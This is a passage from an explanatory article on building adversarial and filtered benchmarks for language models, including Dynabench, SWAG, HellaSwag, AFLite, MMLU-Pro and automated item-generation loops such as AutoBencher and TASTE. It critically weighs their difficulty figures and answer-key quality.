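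To test how much the selection depended on one particular copy of a model, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each reference model on the same data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original models had matched none of the answers exactly, by design. The retrained BERT got 18.9% of the test questions in its set exactly right, RoBERTa 16.1% and BiDAF 11.6%. So for up to a fifth of the questions, retraining the model removed the weakness that the writers had found. Bartolo and colleagues recommend using several models at once, as Nie and colleagues had done from round 2 on.

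The longest run of words that a question shares with its passage averages three words in SQuAD and two in the set built against RoBERTa. The instructions told writers to avoid words from the passage, which makes a question harder for a model that relies on matching words. The new questions also required comparisons, background knowledge or combining several facts more often.

Questions that fooled a weak model were the first to stop being difficult. After training on SQuAD and all three new sets, RoBERTa scored 74.1% on the BiDAF questions, close to the human 78.5%, but only 52.7% on those selected against RoBERTa. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six small and mid-sized open models on the dataset, and the best, Gemma 3 27B, reached an F1 of 68.5%. Those models are far from the strongest available now.

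### Dynabench: a permanent home for the method

Both projects collected their items and then stopped. Facebook wanted the rounds to continue, so in 2020 it released Dynabench, a website where people could try to fool current models at any time. Its designers, Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, explain in *Dynabench* (2021) that each new round would start from the best models available at the time.

Dynabench opened with four tasks: inference, reading comprehension, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. The first two continued the work of Adversarial NLI and Beat the AI, respectively. For the fourth round of inference, the team used two models with different designs so that the problems would be less closely fitted to a single model.

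In the first of these new tasks, some writers wrote sentences from scratch, while others edited a sentence from a real review until the model got it wrong. Editing worked better and gave more varied language. For hate speech, the team hired and trained analysts instead of using online workers, and retrained the model after each of four rounds. The final model scored 94% on HateCheck, a separate set of diagnostic tests, which is useful evidence because those tests were not written to fool it.

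Kiela and colleagues report verified error rates ranging from 33% for inference to 44% for hate speech, and take them as proof that the field's problems were "far from solved". But Nie and colleagues had earlier reported 9.5% for inference over their three rounds, which supplied more than 99% of the 170,294 inference items on Dynabench. The two papers must have counted differently, so the 33% isn't evidence of a sudden rise in errors.

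Kiela and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that writers may concentrate on the latest model's weak spot while new models forget what older rounds taught them. They therefore advise testing on all rounds and on good fixed benchmarks, and perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. Another objection is that the method needs a clear verdict on whether the model was wrong, which is easy for a label or a highlighted answer but difficult for a summary or an essay. They suggest asking the writer to judge whether the output is good enough, but leave this for future research.

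An Adversarial NLI item cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI, and the price goes up as models become harder to fool. Kiela and colleagues were betting that the items would stay useful for longer, and they seem to have been right about that. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models and found that even the best stayed below 70% on round 3 of Adversarial NLI, five years after its release, while the top scores on some older inference benchmarks were reaching 80–90%. But it also found that, among the papers announcing large language models, only GPT-3's had reported a score on any benchmark of this type.

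Facebook kept extending Dynabench for a while. In May 2021 it announced Dynaboard (Facebook AI, *Dynaboard*, 2021), which let developers submit the model itself. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues' *Dynaboard* (2021) describes how the platform ran each model in the cloud and measured its speed, memory use and robustness as well as its accuracy. This also made it easier to run new models on old rounds. *Dynatask* (2022), a software library for setting up new tasks on the platform, followed a year later.

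Facebook has since handed Dynabench over to MLCommons, an industry association best known for MLPerf, a set of tests of computing speed. Facebook Research's *dynabench* code page now directs visitors to MLCommons. The association formed a working group to develop the platform and broadened its purpose beyond fooling models to include benchmarks for datasets and for methods of improving them.

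## How does filtering remove the problems a model finds easy?

Dynabench relied on people to keep finding new ways to fool a model. *Adversarial filtering* uses software instead. The software starts with a large supply of existing material, finds what a model handles easily, and removes or replaces it.

### SWAG: replacing the easy wrong answers

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method and used it to build a multiple-choice test of common sense. Each question gives a video caption and the first words of the next one, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She". The model picks one of four endings. The correct ending comes from the real caption (she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys"), and a language model wrote the other three.

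People who write wrong answers leave clues in them, as they did in SNLI, but machine-written text has a recognizable style too. Zellers and colleagues therefore generated 1,023 endings for every question and searched for the ones that looked most like real captions:

1. Give each question nine of its generated endings.
2. Split the questions at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the 80% to tell real endings from generated ones.
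4. In the 20%, find the generated endings that the classifier rates below the real one. These are the easy ones.
5. For each question, replace two easy endings with unused ones that the classifier rates higher. Return to step 2, and stop when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

The classifier combined four simple models that used only stylistic features, such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance.

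Workers then saw the real ending among five generated ones and chose the best two. The real ending was in their top two 73.7% of the time. The team dropped generated endings that workers rated best or called gibberish. The finished set of 113,000 questions cost $23,000, or about 20 cents each. The best model scored 59.2% and people scored 88%.

### HellaSwag: the same procedure with stronger models

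Two months later, the largest version of BERT scored 86.3%, according to *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model. The human score came from only 100 questions, which gives it a standard error of about 3 points, so BERT had practically matched it.

In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how BERT answered SWAG questions. They showed it only the endings, without the captions, and its accuracy fell by just 12 points, to 74.8%. When they also scrambled the words in each ending, BERT still got 60.4%, more than the best model in the original SWAG paper had scored on intact questions. BERT had probably learned mainly to recognize machine-written text.

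To test whether the filter had been too weak or the generated endings too poor, the team ran the procedure again with BERT as the filter. They found that a strong filter was not enough without a good generator. BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75% on SWAG's old endings, however many the procedure replaced, but it fell below 30% on endings from GPT, a better language model from OpenAI.

The team then built HellaSwag with GPT as the generator and BERT as the filter, and added how-to articles from the website WikiHow. Filtering reduced BERT's accuracy to about 35% when the WikiHow endings were one sentence long, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three, since a longer text has more room for a detectable mistake. The team settled on two-sentence endings, which BERT handled badly but people still found almost trivial.

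The video captions needed more repair because many of the "wrong" endings were plausible. After filtering, BERT scored 25.5% on them, but people scored only 60%. Workers flagged these endings over several rounds and the team replaced them, until people scored 94%. BERT's score also rose, to 51.7% on the finished caption questions, so some of the difficulty after filtering had come from flawed questions.

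| Accuracy | SWAG (2018) | HellaSwag (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| ESIM+ELMo, best model when SWAG came out | 59.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT | 78.0% | 41.7% |
| BERT, largest version | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| People | 88.0% | 95.6% |

HellaSwag is an early example of builders making a benchmark harder by repeating the same procedure. People did better on it than on its predecessor, SWAG, while all three models did much worse. ESIM+ELMo wasn't used to build HellaSwag, yet its score still fell 26 points, so the new questions were not hard only because of a quirk of BERT. However, the filter can't explain the whole drop, because the endings were also longer and many of the texts were new.

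Zellers and colleagues expected models to catch up again. The large version of BERT scored 63% on WikiHow questions they had filtered with a version a third its size, so a model stronger than the filter recovers a good part of the lost accuracy. They planned to respond by building another dataset in the same format with the best generator and filter available. Developers have kept using HellaSwag instead. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) finds it in the reports for models as recent as Gemma 3 and OLMo 3.

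### AFLite: scoring how predictable each item is

SWAG's procedure needs a generator, and it retrains the filter on every pass, which is expensive with a model like BERT. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, avoided both with an algorithm called AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". It removes whole items and changes nothing in the ones it keeps:

1. Train a model such as RoBERTa on a small part of the pool, then set that part aside. Use the model to convert every other item into a list of numbers, called its representation. These lists stay fixed from here on.
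2. Pick a random training set from the pool and train a simple classifier on it, one that predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the numbers. Have it predict the answers to all the other items.
3. Repeat step 2 with many different random training sets.
4. Give each item *i* a predictability score, *p*(*i*) = (correct predictions for *i*) / (all predictions for *i*). Only classifiers that did not train on *i* count.
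5. Among items that score at least a threshold *τ*, remove the *k* with the highest scores.
6. Return to step 2 with the smaller pool. Stop when a pass removes fewer than *k* items or the pool reaches a minimum size.

A high score means a simple rule learned from *other* items correctly predicts the answer to this one. AFLite therefore detects patterns shared across the pool rather than testing whether RoBERTa can solve each item.

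Here are five invented items with invented scores. Each has two possible answers, and every item gets 40 predictions per pass. The threshold is 0.75 and each pass removes at most two items. (A real pool needs thousands of items, since a classifier could learn nothing from so few.)

| Item | Answer | First pass | Second pass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia finished the soup but left the salad because the ____ was delicious. | soup | 38/40 = 0.95 | – | Removed |
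| Tom kept the lamp but threw out the chair because the ____ was broken. | chair | 36/40 = 0.90 | – | Removed |
| Priya followed the guide but ignored the map because the ____ was reliable. | guide | 32/40 = 0.80 | 26/40 = 0.65 | Kept |
| Leo is taller than Omar, so ____ had to duck under the branch. | Leo | 22/40 = 0.55 | 20/40 = 0.50 | Kept |
| Maya lent Ruth her only umbrella, so ____ got wet on the way home. | Maya | 12/40 = 0.30 | 14/40 = 0.35 | Kept |

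In the first three problems, a pleasant word refers to the thing the person chose and an unpleasant word to the thing they rejected. All three score above 0.75, but the limit is two, so the procedure removes only the soup and chair problems. The new classifiers have fewer examples of this pattern to learn from. The guide problem's score drops to 0.65 and no problem reaches the threshold, so the procedure stops. A single pass without a limit would also have removed the guide problem.

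The umbrella item scores worse than a coin flip because the patterns in the pool point to the wrong person. An item with a wrong answer key could score just as low, and AFLite would keep it too.

### WinoGrande and what the filter took out

Sakaguchi and colleagues first used AFLite on WinoGrande, a large set of puzzles based on the Winograd Schema Challenge. The original challenge had 273 expert-written puzzles, on which language models had reached about 90% accuracy. The puzzles come in pairs that differ by a word or so. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large or too small. "It" refers to the trophy in the first version and the suitcase in the second.

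Online workers wrote 77,000 such questions, and 53,000 passed a check by other workers. The team set aside 6,000 of these to train RoBERTa, then ran AFLite on the other 47,000. Each pass used 64 classifiers, each trained on 10,000 questions, and removed at most 500 questions, with a threshold of 0.75. After more than 60 passes, 12,282 questions remained.

The filter discarded a question about a monkey that loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them exciting (or, in the twin, dull), which follows the same pattern as the soup sentence. It kept a question about which of two boys had less time before school, given when each woke up.

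People scored 94.0% on the filtered test, and RoBERTa scored 79.1% after training on nearly 41,000 questions, including those AFLite had discarded. When RoBERTa trained on only the 9,248 filtered training questions, it scored at chance. The size of the training set doesn't explain this, because RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 unfiltered questions. RoBERTa learned something from the discarded questions that still worked on the filtered test. This may have been common sense or a pattern that AFLite failed to remove.

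Filtering also broke up many of the pairs. A model that always prefers "trophy" gets one of the two trophy questions right, but if the test includes only one of them, it scores either 100% or 0%. Sakaguchi and colleagues reported that about a third of the questions had no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives a figure of slightly more than half. By then the UNICORN system had reached 91.2% on WinoGrande. GPT-4 later got 87.5% with only a few examples to learn from, according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

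*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested the algorithm more thoroughly. On SNLI, AFLite reduced the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. With 92,000 random items it scored 88.3%, so most of the drop came from the choice of items rather than their number. A simpler filter that used one model and one pass left RoBERTa at 72.1%, which suggests that the repeated passes help.

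AFLite probably removed both shortcuts and items that were simply easy. RoBERTa did better on some other tests after training on a filtered third of SNLI than after training on all of it. On one part of HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on overlapping words, it scored 46.3%, up from 28.2% with the full dataset. Removing misleading patterns should produce gains like this, although several other tests showed little change. But human accuracy on SNLI also fell after filtering, from 88.1% to 77.8%, and Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may discard items that are easy for good reasons.

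Filtering with a stronger model leaves a harder test. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied AFLite to the test items of four datasets, using representations from each of 18 models in turn. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and the ranking of models had become unstable. The first pass often removed more than half the items because this version of AFLite had no limit on how many test items it could remove.

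### Letting a panel of models vote

Newer models can answer questions without training on the dataset first, so the filter can be much simpler. The builders run several models on every item and drop the items that too many of them solve. Humanity's Last Exam also tested its questions on several models before accepting them.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) used this method in *MMLU-Pro* to filter MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The best models' scores on MMLU had stalled at 86–87%. They tested the questions on a panel of eight small open models, including four versions of Llama 2, and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four models answered correctly.

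Filtering with a panel of models drops fewer questions because of lucky guesses than filtering with a single reference model. On four-option questions, a single model would guess right on a quarter of the questions it can't solve, and the filter would drop them. If eight models guess independently, the chance that at least five are right is under 3%. The real figure is probably higher, since the panel's four versions of Llama 2 will often make the same guess.

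GPT-4o scored 72.6% on MMLU-Pro, down from 87.4% on MMLU, and its lead over GPT-4 Turbo grew from 1 point to 9. It is unclear how much of this came from the filter, because Wang and colleagues also added harder questions from other sources, raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, and had experts remove faulty questions.

Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, looked at the original MMLU questions that survived both the filter and the expert review. On these questions, 31 models that had scored below 40% on the full set got between 24.2% and 27.3%, about the score expected from guessing. The selection gave stronger models more room to improve their scores but made it hard to tell the weaker ones apart.

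Li also shows that a model's own vote can never raise its score. Suppose exactly four of the other seven models solve a question. The filter then removes the question if the eighth model also solves it and keeps it otherwise. So whenever a model's vote changes the outcome, the filter either drops a question the model got right or keeps one it got wrong. In simulations with MMLU-Pro's rule, being on a panel of eight lowered a model's score by about 6.5 points compared with having another model take its place. On a panel of 64, the drop was about 1 point.

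BigCodeBench-Hard uses a far bigger panel of models and adds criteria that don't depend on any model. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* (2024), the builders started with 1,140 Python programming tasks and found 626 that resembled questions real programmers had asked online. From these they kept the 148 that needed more than two software libraries, had a longer than average solution, and had a solve rate below 50% among all the models on the benchmark's leaderboard. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (late 2025) used this subset because models were scoring close to the maximum on the easier tasks.

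The two rules treat ties differently. MMLU-Pro keeps a question that exactly half the panel solves, and BigCodeBench-Hard drops it. This makes a big difference when the panel is small. *ARCH-B* (2026), a test of architectural knowledge, ran four models on 2,200 generated questions and kept the 1,013 that at most two of them solved. Of those, 610 had been solved by exactly two models, so BigCodeBench-Hard's rule would have left only 403.

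Other recent benchmarks rank items instead of setting a cutoff. *ActuBench* (2026), a test of actuarial reasoning, keeps the 100 questions, out of 200, on which models did worst. This rule always yields enough questions, but it guarantees only that they are harder than the ones it drops. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) had 599 candidate tasks on which leading models scored too high, and used three of those models to pick the hardest groups of related tasks.

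### Cheaper than rewriting, but limited by the pool

Once builders have a set of problems, filtering them takes little more than computing time, and builders can repeat it whenever a stronger model comes out. Rewriting the problems, as with the Boolean expressions in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, requires an expert to study the model's answers each time.

The items may not be cheap, however. WinoGrande's writers earned 40 cents per pair of questions, and fewer than one in six questions survived filtering. Writing alone therefore cost about $1.25 per surviving question, more than the roughly $1.00 that Adversarial NLI paid to write and check an item. The discarded questions were still used as training data.

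Repeating the filter is also getting more urgent. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of answering questions from a large collection of documents, first removed questions that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 could answer from memory. It then moved questions that agents built on those two models both solved to an easier set, which cut the hard set from 246 questions to 133. By the time the paper was written, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could answer from memory some of the questions that had passed the first filter.

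Each round of filtering leaves fewer questions. If a second and third round removed the same share as ARCH-B's first, its 1,013 questions would shrink to about 466 and then 215. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error would grow from 1.6 to 3.4 points, so the test would become worse at separating similar models even if its difficulty were ideal. No threshold will help if the pool contains no questions that are hard for the next model.

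Builders then have to add new material, as Wang and colleagues did for MMLU-Pro. SWAG's procedure used a generator to supply it, but the filter could only select from what the generator produced. Even with 1,023 endings available for each question, too few led BERT to a wrong answer.

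## Can AI systems write harder problems for other AI systems?

SWAG's generator wrote its wrong endings in advance and never learned which of them had fooled the filter. Newer systems pass that information back, so a language model can use the results of one round to write better items in the next. The loop usually runs like this:

1. A language model, the proposer, writes a new item or rewrites an old one.
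2. A checker confirms that the item makes sense and has the right answer. This may be a program or another language model.
3. The reference model attempts the item.
4. The proposer sees the result and tries again.

A round takes little human work because no one has to write items by hand. But a proposer looking for items that the reference model gets wrong can produce them by writing a wrong answer key, so the method depends heavily on step 2.

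### AutoBencher: searching for weak topics

*AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) searches for difficult topics rather than difficult questions. In each round, GPT-4 proposes five topics within a field such as history and writes 50 questions on each. The reference model answers them, and GPT-4 receives the reference model's accuracy on each topic, perhaps 90% on the main events of the Second World War and 70% on the history of science. GPT-4 then proposes five more topics that it predicts will be harder. After eight rounds, the system picks the best topic found, and GPT-4 writes a larger set of questions about it.

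A search for difficulty alone would probably end in obscure trivia, so a history topic qualifies only if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. The system ranks the qualifying topics by

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability.

Difficulty is one minus the best model's accuracy, and separability is the average distance of the models' accuracies from their mean. If three models score 50%, 60% and 70%, difficulty is 0.3 and separability is about 0.067. Novelty is high when the models' ranking differs from the ranking older benchmarks would predict.

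To keep the answers correct, GPT-4 gets help that the reference model doesn't. It writes history questions from Wikipedia articles and writes Python code to compute the answers to math questions. This also lets it write questions it couldn't have answered unaided. A whole run costs about $15.

The table shows how often the best model was wrong. In the version without feedback, GPT-4 was asked for difficult topics but was never given any results.

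| Field | Existing benchmark | Without feedback | Full AutoBencher |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 10.3% | 25.7% | 44.0% |
| Economics | 5.6% | 20.6% | 32.1% |
| Science | 40.0% | 14.4% | 47.5% |
| Math | 38.6% | – | 51.4% |
| Multilingual questions | 60.6% | – | 11.3% |

Li and colleagues report that their datasets produce 22% more errors than existing benchmarks. This seems to mean percentage points in the first three fields, where the average rise is 22.6. They also write that the improvement holds in every field, but their table shows that the multilingual questions became far easier, so either that row or their statement must be wrong.

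Feedback made the tests much harder on average. In the first three fields, the best model's average error rate was 19% on the existing benchmarks, 20% on tests made without feedback and 41% on tests made with it. Simply asking GPT-4 for hard topics therefore barely raised the average error rate, and in science it made the test much easier.

These error rates don't come from held-out models, because the final ranking of topics uses the accuracies of all the models tested. The final questions are new, though, so the system didn't select individual questions because a model had failed them.

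### BeTaL: aiming for a chosen score

A test can also end up too hard, as some tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard did. *Automating Benchmark Design* (Dsouza, Vishwakarma and colleagues, 2025) describes BeTaL, a system that avoids this by aiming for a particular score.

BeTaL needs a program that generates items and has settings that affect their difficulty. In one task, pieces move around a grid and the model has to give their final positions. The settings include the size of the grid and the number and kinds of moves. The program also computes the answers, so they are correct as long as the program has no errors.

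A language model called the designer chooses the settings, and the program uses them to generate a small set of items. The reference model, OpenAI's o4-mini, attempts the items, and the designer receives the score and chooses new settings. After ten rounds, BeTaL keeps the settings whose score came closest to the target.

Dsouza and colleagues tried target scores of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% on three tasks: the grid task, finding the arithmetic steps that turn one number into another, and serving airline customers. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the target and o4-mini's score. Where a designer was involved, the figure is averaged over GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4.

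| Method | Uses earlier results | Arithmetic | Grid | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random settings | No | 21.2 | 25.4 | 37.3 |
| Designer, one try | No | 20.3 | 36.8 | 22.5 |
| Designer, best of ten according to a trained predictor | No | 28.2 | 32.6 | 15.5 |
| Designer, best of ten according to tests on o4-mini | No | 17.4 | 30.4 | 16.4 |
| Random search that varies good settings | Yes | 13.1 | 8.4 | 21.3 |
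| BeTaL | Yes | 9.7 | 5.9 | 10.4 |

The most informative comparison is between BeTaL and a method that takes the best of ten tries tested on o4-mini. That method also tests the designer's proposals on the reference model, but the designer isn't given the results of earlier proposals. BeTaL's gap is smaller on all three tasks, and on the grid task it is a fifth as large.

On the grid task, though, random search did nearly as well without any language model, so the feedback may matter more there than the designer's reasoning. The results are also noisy, since each experiment ran only three times. With GPT-5 as the designer, BeTaL's gap on the grid task was 5.3 ± 12.8 points. Claude Opus 4.1 did as well on arithmetic with a single try (11.7) as with the full loop (11.8).

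BeTaL can make a test easier as well as harder, so it has no single before-and-after figure for difficulty. Dsouza and colleagues tested the finished items on two held-out models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which performed about as well as o4-mini on the airline task.

Claude Opus 4.1 also invented settings for the airline task, such as how cooperative the customer is, and the researchers programmed the feasible ones by hand. With these settings, BeTaL came within 2 points of some of the harder targets but missed easier ones by up to 24 points, compared with up to 16 points using the settings people had designed.

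### ArenaBencher and ATAD: rewriting one item at a time

*ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the items of existing benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. GPT-4o first describes the ability an item tests, then writes five new versions meant to test the same ability. It also checks these versions and removes any with a wrong answer. Three models, drawn from a pool of six small open models, attempt the rest. The versions these models handle worst become examples for the next round, and after three rounds the hardest version replaces the original item.

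Liu and colleagues use AutoBencher's definition of difficulty, which is one minus the best model's accuracy. Difficulty rose from 9.9% to 41.4% on GSM8K and from 31.4% to 47.0% on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning. With feedback from one model at a time instead of three, difficulty reached only 36.3% on GSM8K and 43.3% on CommonsenseQA. This fits Bartolo and colleagues' advice to use several models at once.

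However, all six models in the pool both helped choose the items and produced these scores, so part of the rise comes from the selection itself, as BERT's zero on Adversarial NLI did.

The paper also says that the new items are fairer and "improve model separability". These claims can't both be true, because its fairness score, which measures how evenly failures are spread across the models, is 100% minus separability. On GSM8K, separability fell from 15.2 to 12.2, so the test became harder but slightly worse at distinguishing between these six models.

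*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon et al., 2026) presents ATAD, which makes an item harder only after the reference model has solved it. A "teacher" model writes an easy item, a checker approves it or sends it back, and a "student", the reference model, attempts it. If the student fails, the item goes into the benchmark. If the student solves it, the checker reads the student's explanation and suggests to the teacher how to make the item harder.

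The task in most of the items is to find the sentence that doesn't belong in a short passage. In an easy item, a sentence about photosynthesis appears among several about cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. In a harder version, the odd sentence is about social conformity, which is also a topic in psychology.

Usually one model plays all three roles. When GPT-4o did so, its accuracy fell 21.9 points, from 94.3% on the first versions of the items to 72.4% on the final ones. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.7 points for eight uninvolved models from other companies, so the added difficulty was not specific to GPT-4o.

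Yoa and colleagues report that accuracy fell by an average of 37.3 percentage points across four such benchmarks and twelve models. The average fall calculated from their table of scores is about 28 points, or about 36% of the original accuracy, so they may have reported a relative change as percentage points.

GPT-4o could still solve 72% of a benchmark meant to collect its failures, probably because many of the items were ones it had already solved. The loop allows only a limited number of attempts, and if the teacher can't produce a valid item that the student fails within that limit, the last valid one goes into the benchmark anyway.

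The items can also be easier than their difficulty labels suggest. In a separate experiment, the team followed items through four levels, from "Easy" to "Impossible". On average, the tested models solved 71% of the "Impossible" items that GPT-4o produced and 60% of those from Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### TRACE and TASTE: starting from the solution

Agent tasks, which take many steps with tools such as a web browser or a booking system, are harder to rewrite. Changing one date in a request to book a flight can make the request impossible to fulfill. TRACE and TASTE deal with this by working out a solution first and then writing a task to match it.

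Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Evolving Agent Benchmarks*, used TRACE to extend GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, reading files and similar work. In their example, an agent starts with a simple question about the name of Taylor Swift's first album. It finds the actor in one of the album's music videos, then a television series he starred in, then his own music career, and records every tool call and its result. It then writes a question that follows this path and asks for the first studio album of the video's male lead.

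TRACE accepts the new task only if a checker can rerun each recorded step with the same result and finds the reasoning sound. A language model compares the old and new solutions to judge whether the new task is harder. Finally, another agent attempts the task without seeing the solution, and TRACE rejects any task that this agent solves reliably. This last test removed 42 tasks in each round.

The four models used to measure difficulty were all held out. They averaged 35.5% on the original GAIA, 21.3% after one round and 16.7% after two. The reported scores are consistent with new sets of 73 and 69 tasks, which gives each model's score a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the second drop could be due to chance. The first drop is more convincing, but part of it comes from screening, because new tasks were included only if an agent failed them, while the original GAIA tasks were not screened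 this way.

Guo and colleagues also ran TRACE on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high school students. The largest model they tested, Qwen3-235B, scored 94.0% on the originals, 90.3% after two rounds and 71.7% after four.

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) introduces harder versions of three customer service tests, for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. In each test, an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. The agent passes if the database ends up in the right state.

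The TASTE system begins by sampling sequences of tools, for example one that finds a booking, cancels it and sends the customer a voucher. A simple statistical model learns which tools can plausibly follow one another from a language model's judgments of earlier samples. After training, 86.7% of its sequences were plausible, compared with 6.7% when it picked tools at random. TASTE then selects a varied set of sequences, and a language model writes a customer's story and database records for each one.

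The system then checks and repairs each task before trying to make it harder:

1. A program runs the intended solution to make sure that it works.
2. An agent attempts the task with hints, which are the correct tool calls in shuffled order with some details missing.
3. If the task fails either check, the system writes it again. After repeated failures, it switches to a similar sequence of tools.
4. Once the task passes, a language model makes it harder. The customer may become vague or uncooperative, or the database may gain decoys, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.
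5. The system checks the harder version. If it fails, the system tries simpler changes, and if none of them pass, it keeps the original task.

If an attempt to make a task harder fails, the benchmark is therefore left with an easier task rather than a broken one. TASTE also differs from the usual loop because it doesn't use a reference model's failures to guide its changes. It keeps a task only after a model has solved it with hints.

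Keren and colleagues tested 11 pairings of an agent with a simulated customer in each of the three domains. The agent's success rate on a single attempt was lower than on the existing benchmark in 31 of the 33 comparisons. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 72–94% to 34–61%. (The paper's summary gives a low of 28%, but that figure comes from a stricter measure based on three attempts, by which the score on the existing benchmark was 68%.) The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not used to build the tasks, fell much less, by 8 to 13 points.

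The new tasks also use different tool sequences, so step 4 doesn't account for all of this. When the team compared tasks before and after that step, two agents' success rates were 36–55% lower on the harder versions. Building all 278 tasks cost $725.

### How much did people check?

Crowd workers judged about 5% of the answers in AutoBencher's answer key wrong, from 3% in math and economics to 7.2% in science. The best model failed 47.5% of the science questions, so errors in the key could explain only a small part of its failures.

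But some of the questions are flawed in ways this check can miss. One asks, "What was a byproduct of Ford substantially increasing his workers' wages?" The expected answer is that the workers could afford to become customers, but lower staff turnover would be just as good an answer. Another asks what happened to ammonoids, a group of extinct sea animals, *during* the Permian–Triassic extinction, but the expected answer describes something that happened 10 million years earlier. Li and colleagues printed both as randomly chosen examples.

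Three experts examined 100 of ArenaBencher's rewritten GSM8K problems and found 96 correct. Liu and colleagues also describe a rewrite that can't be solved because it leaves out a length of time needed for the calculation. GPT-4o had both written and approved it, which shows the risk of using the same model to write and check problems.

Only models judged the quality of ATAD's items. As a reviewer, GPT-4o approved 38% of the items produced without a checker and 87% of those produced with one, so the checker helped. But GPT-4o had also been the checker, so it rejected 13% of the items it had already approved. The checker's instructions for the harder versions told it to "be lenient", which probably let more weak items through.

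One of ATAD's seven task types looks especially doubtful. The model classifies a paragraph by whether its sentences are in a sensible order. Guessing would score 50%, yet 11 of the 12 tested models averaged between 11% and 32%. Either those 11 all fail to detect the same subtle disorder, or many of the paragraphs read perfectly well and the answer key is wrong. The twelfth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 55%, which is close to chance, though Yoa and colleagues suggest it may have a special strength in this task.

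This one task type could explain much of the increase in difficulty. GPT-4o scored 22% on it in the final version of its own benchmark. If GPT-4o had started at about 94% on this type, the same as its average over all types, this drop alone would account for nearly half of its total fall.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not comprehensively review TRACE's tasks by hand. Rerunning a solution confirms that its steps work, but not that the question has only one answer.

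TASTE has the best evidence that its tasks are sound. Keren and colleagues first tried their hint-assisted agent on older tasks with known faults. It rejected all 8 faulty airline tasks and, judging by the reported rates, 7 of the 9 faulty shop tasks. It also rejected about a fifth of the sound ones. They then manually checked the 15 new tasks that no tested pairing had solved and found all of them valid. At least one pairing had solved each of the other 263, so the right final state was reachable in those too. Checking only the unsolved tasks takes little work and covers the ones most likely to be broken.

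### Do the new items test the same skill?

Some of the rewritten items test something different from the originals. One GAIA question asks for the volume of a fish bag, which the agent can look up in a student paper about feeding a fictional dragon. After two rounds of TRACE, the question was how many kilograms of fish fit into a set of cylindrical containers made from 5 square meters of sheet metal, given a weight limit for each container. The original tests web search, while the new version also requires calculus and some programming.

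Guo and colleagues welcome such changes because they make the tasks more varied, but the changes also affect what the score measures. In the first round, the share of tasks classed mainly as working with images and other media fell from 17.1% to 4.8%. A lower score on the new tasks may reflect weaker math rather than weaker browsing.

ATAD's items can drift in a similar way. In one case, the checker rejected a passage because no sentence clearly stood out. The teacher's replacement included the false claim that the writer Albert Camus based his philosophy of the absurd on quantum mechanics. Knowing something about Camus helps a model spot this claim, but the task was supposed to test whether the model notices that a sentence doesn't fit the passage.

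ArenaBencher stayed closer to the original problems, perhaps because GPT-4o had a written description of the ability it needed to preserve. The experts judged that 95 of the 100 rewritten problems still tested that ability. TASTE keeps the tool sequence fixed when it makes a task harder, but the agent also has to deal with a confusing customer. That seems a reasonable addition to a customer service test.

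BeTaL can drift the least, because its designer can only change settings built into the program. This also limits how hard the items can get. The designer can make the grid larger and add more moves, but that would hardly make the task harder for a model that tracks the pieces by writing code. As with the lengthened Boolean expressions, the remedy would be to change the task itself, which BeTaL's designer can't do.

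## When is a problem that defeats the model not really hard?

All of these methods treat a wrong answer from the reference model as a sign that an item is hard. But an easy item can also end up in the benchmark because the model failed by bad luck or the answer key is wrong. Running the model again reveals bad luck but doesn't fix wrong keys, and it can increase the share of benchmark items that have them.

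### Failing by luck

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem in one run and fail it in the next. Suppose a builder has 1,000 draft items. The reference model solves each of 800 easy items with probability 0.9 and each of the other 200, the hard items, with probability 0.2. Its average score on the whole pool is 76%.

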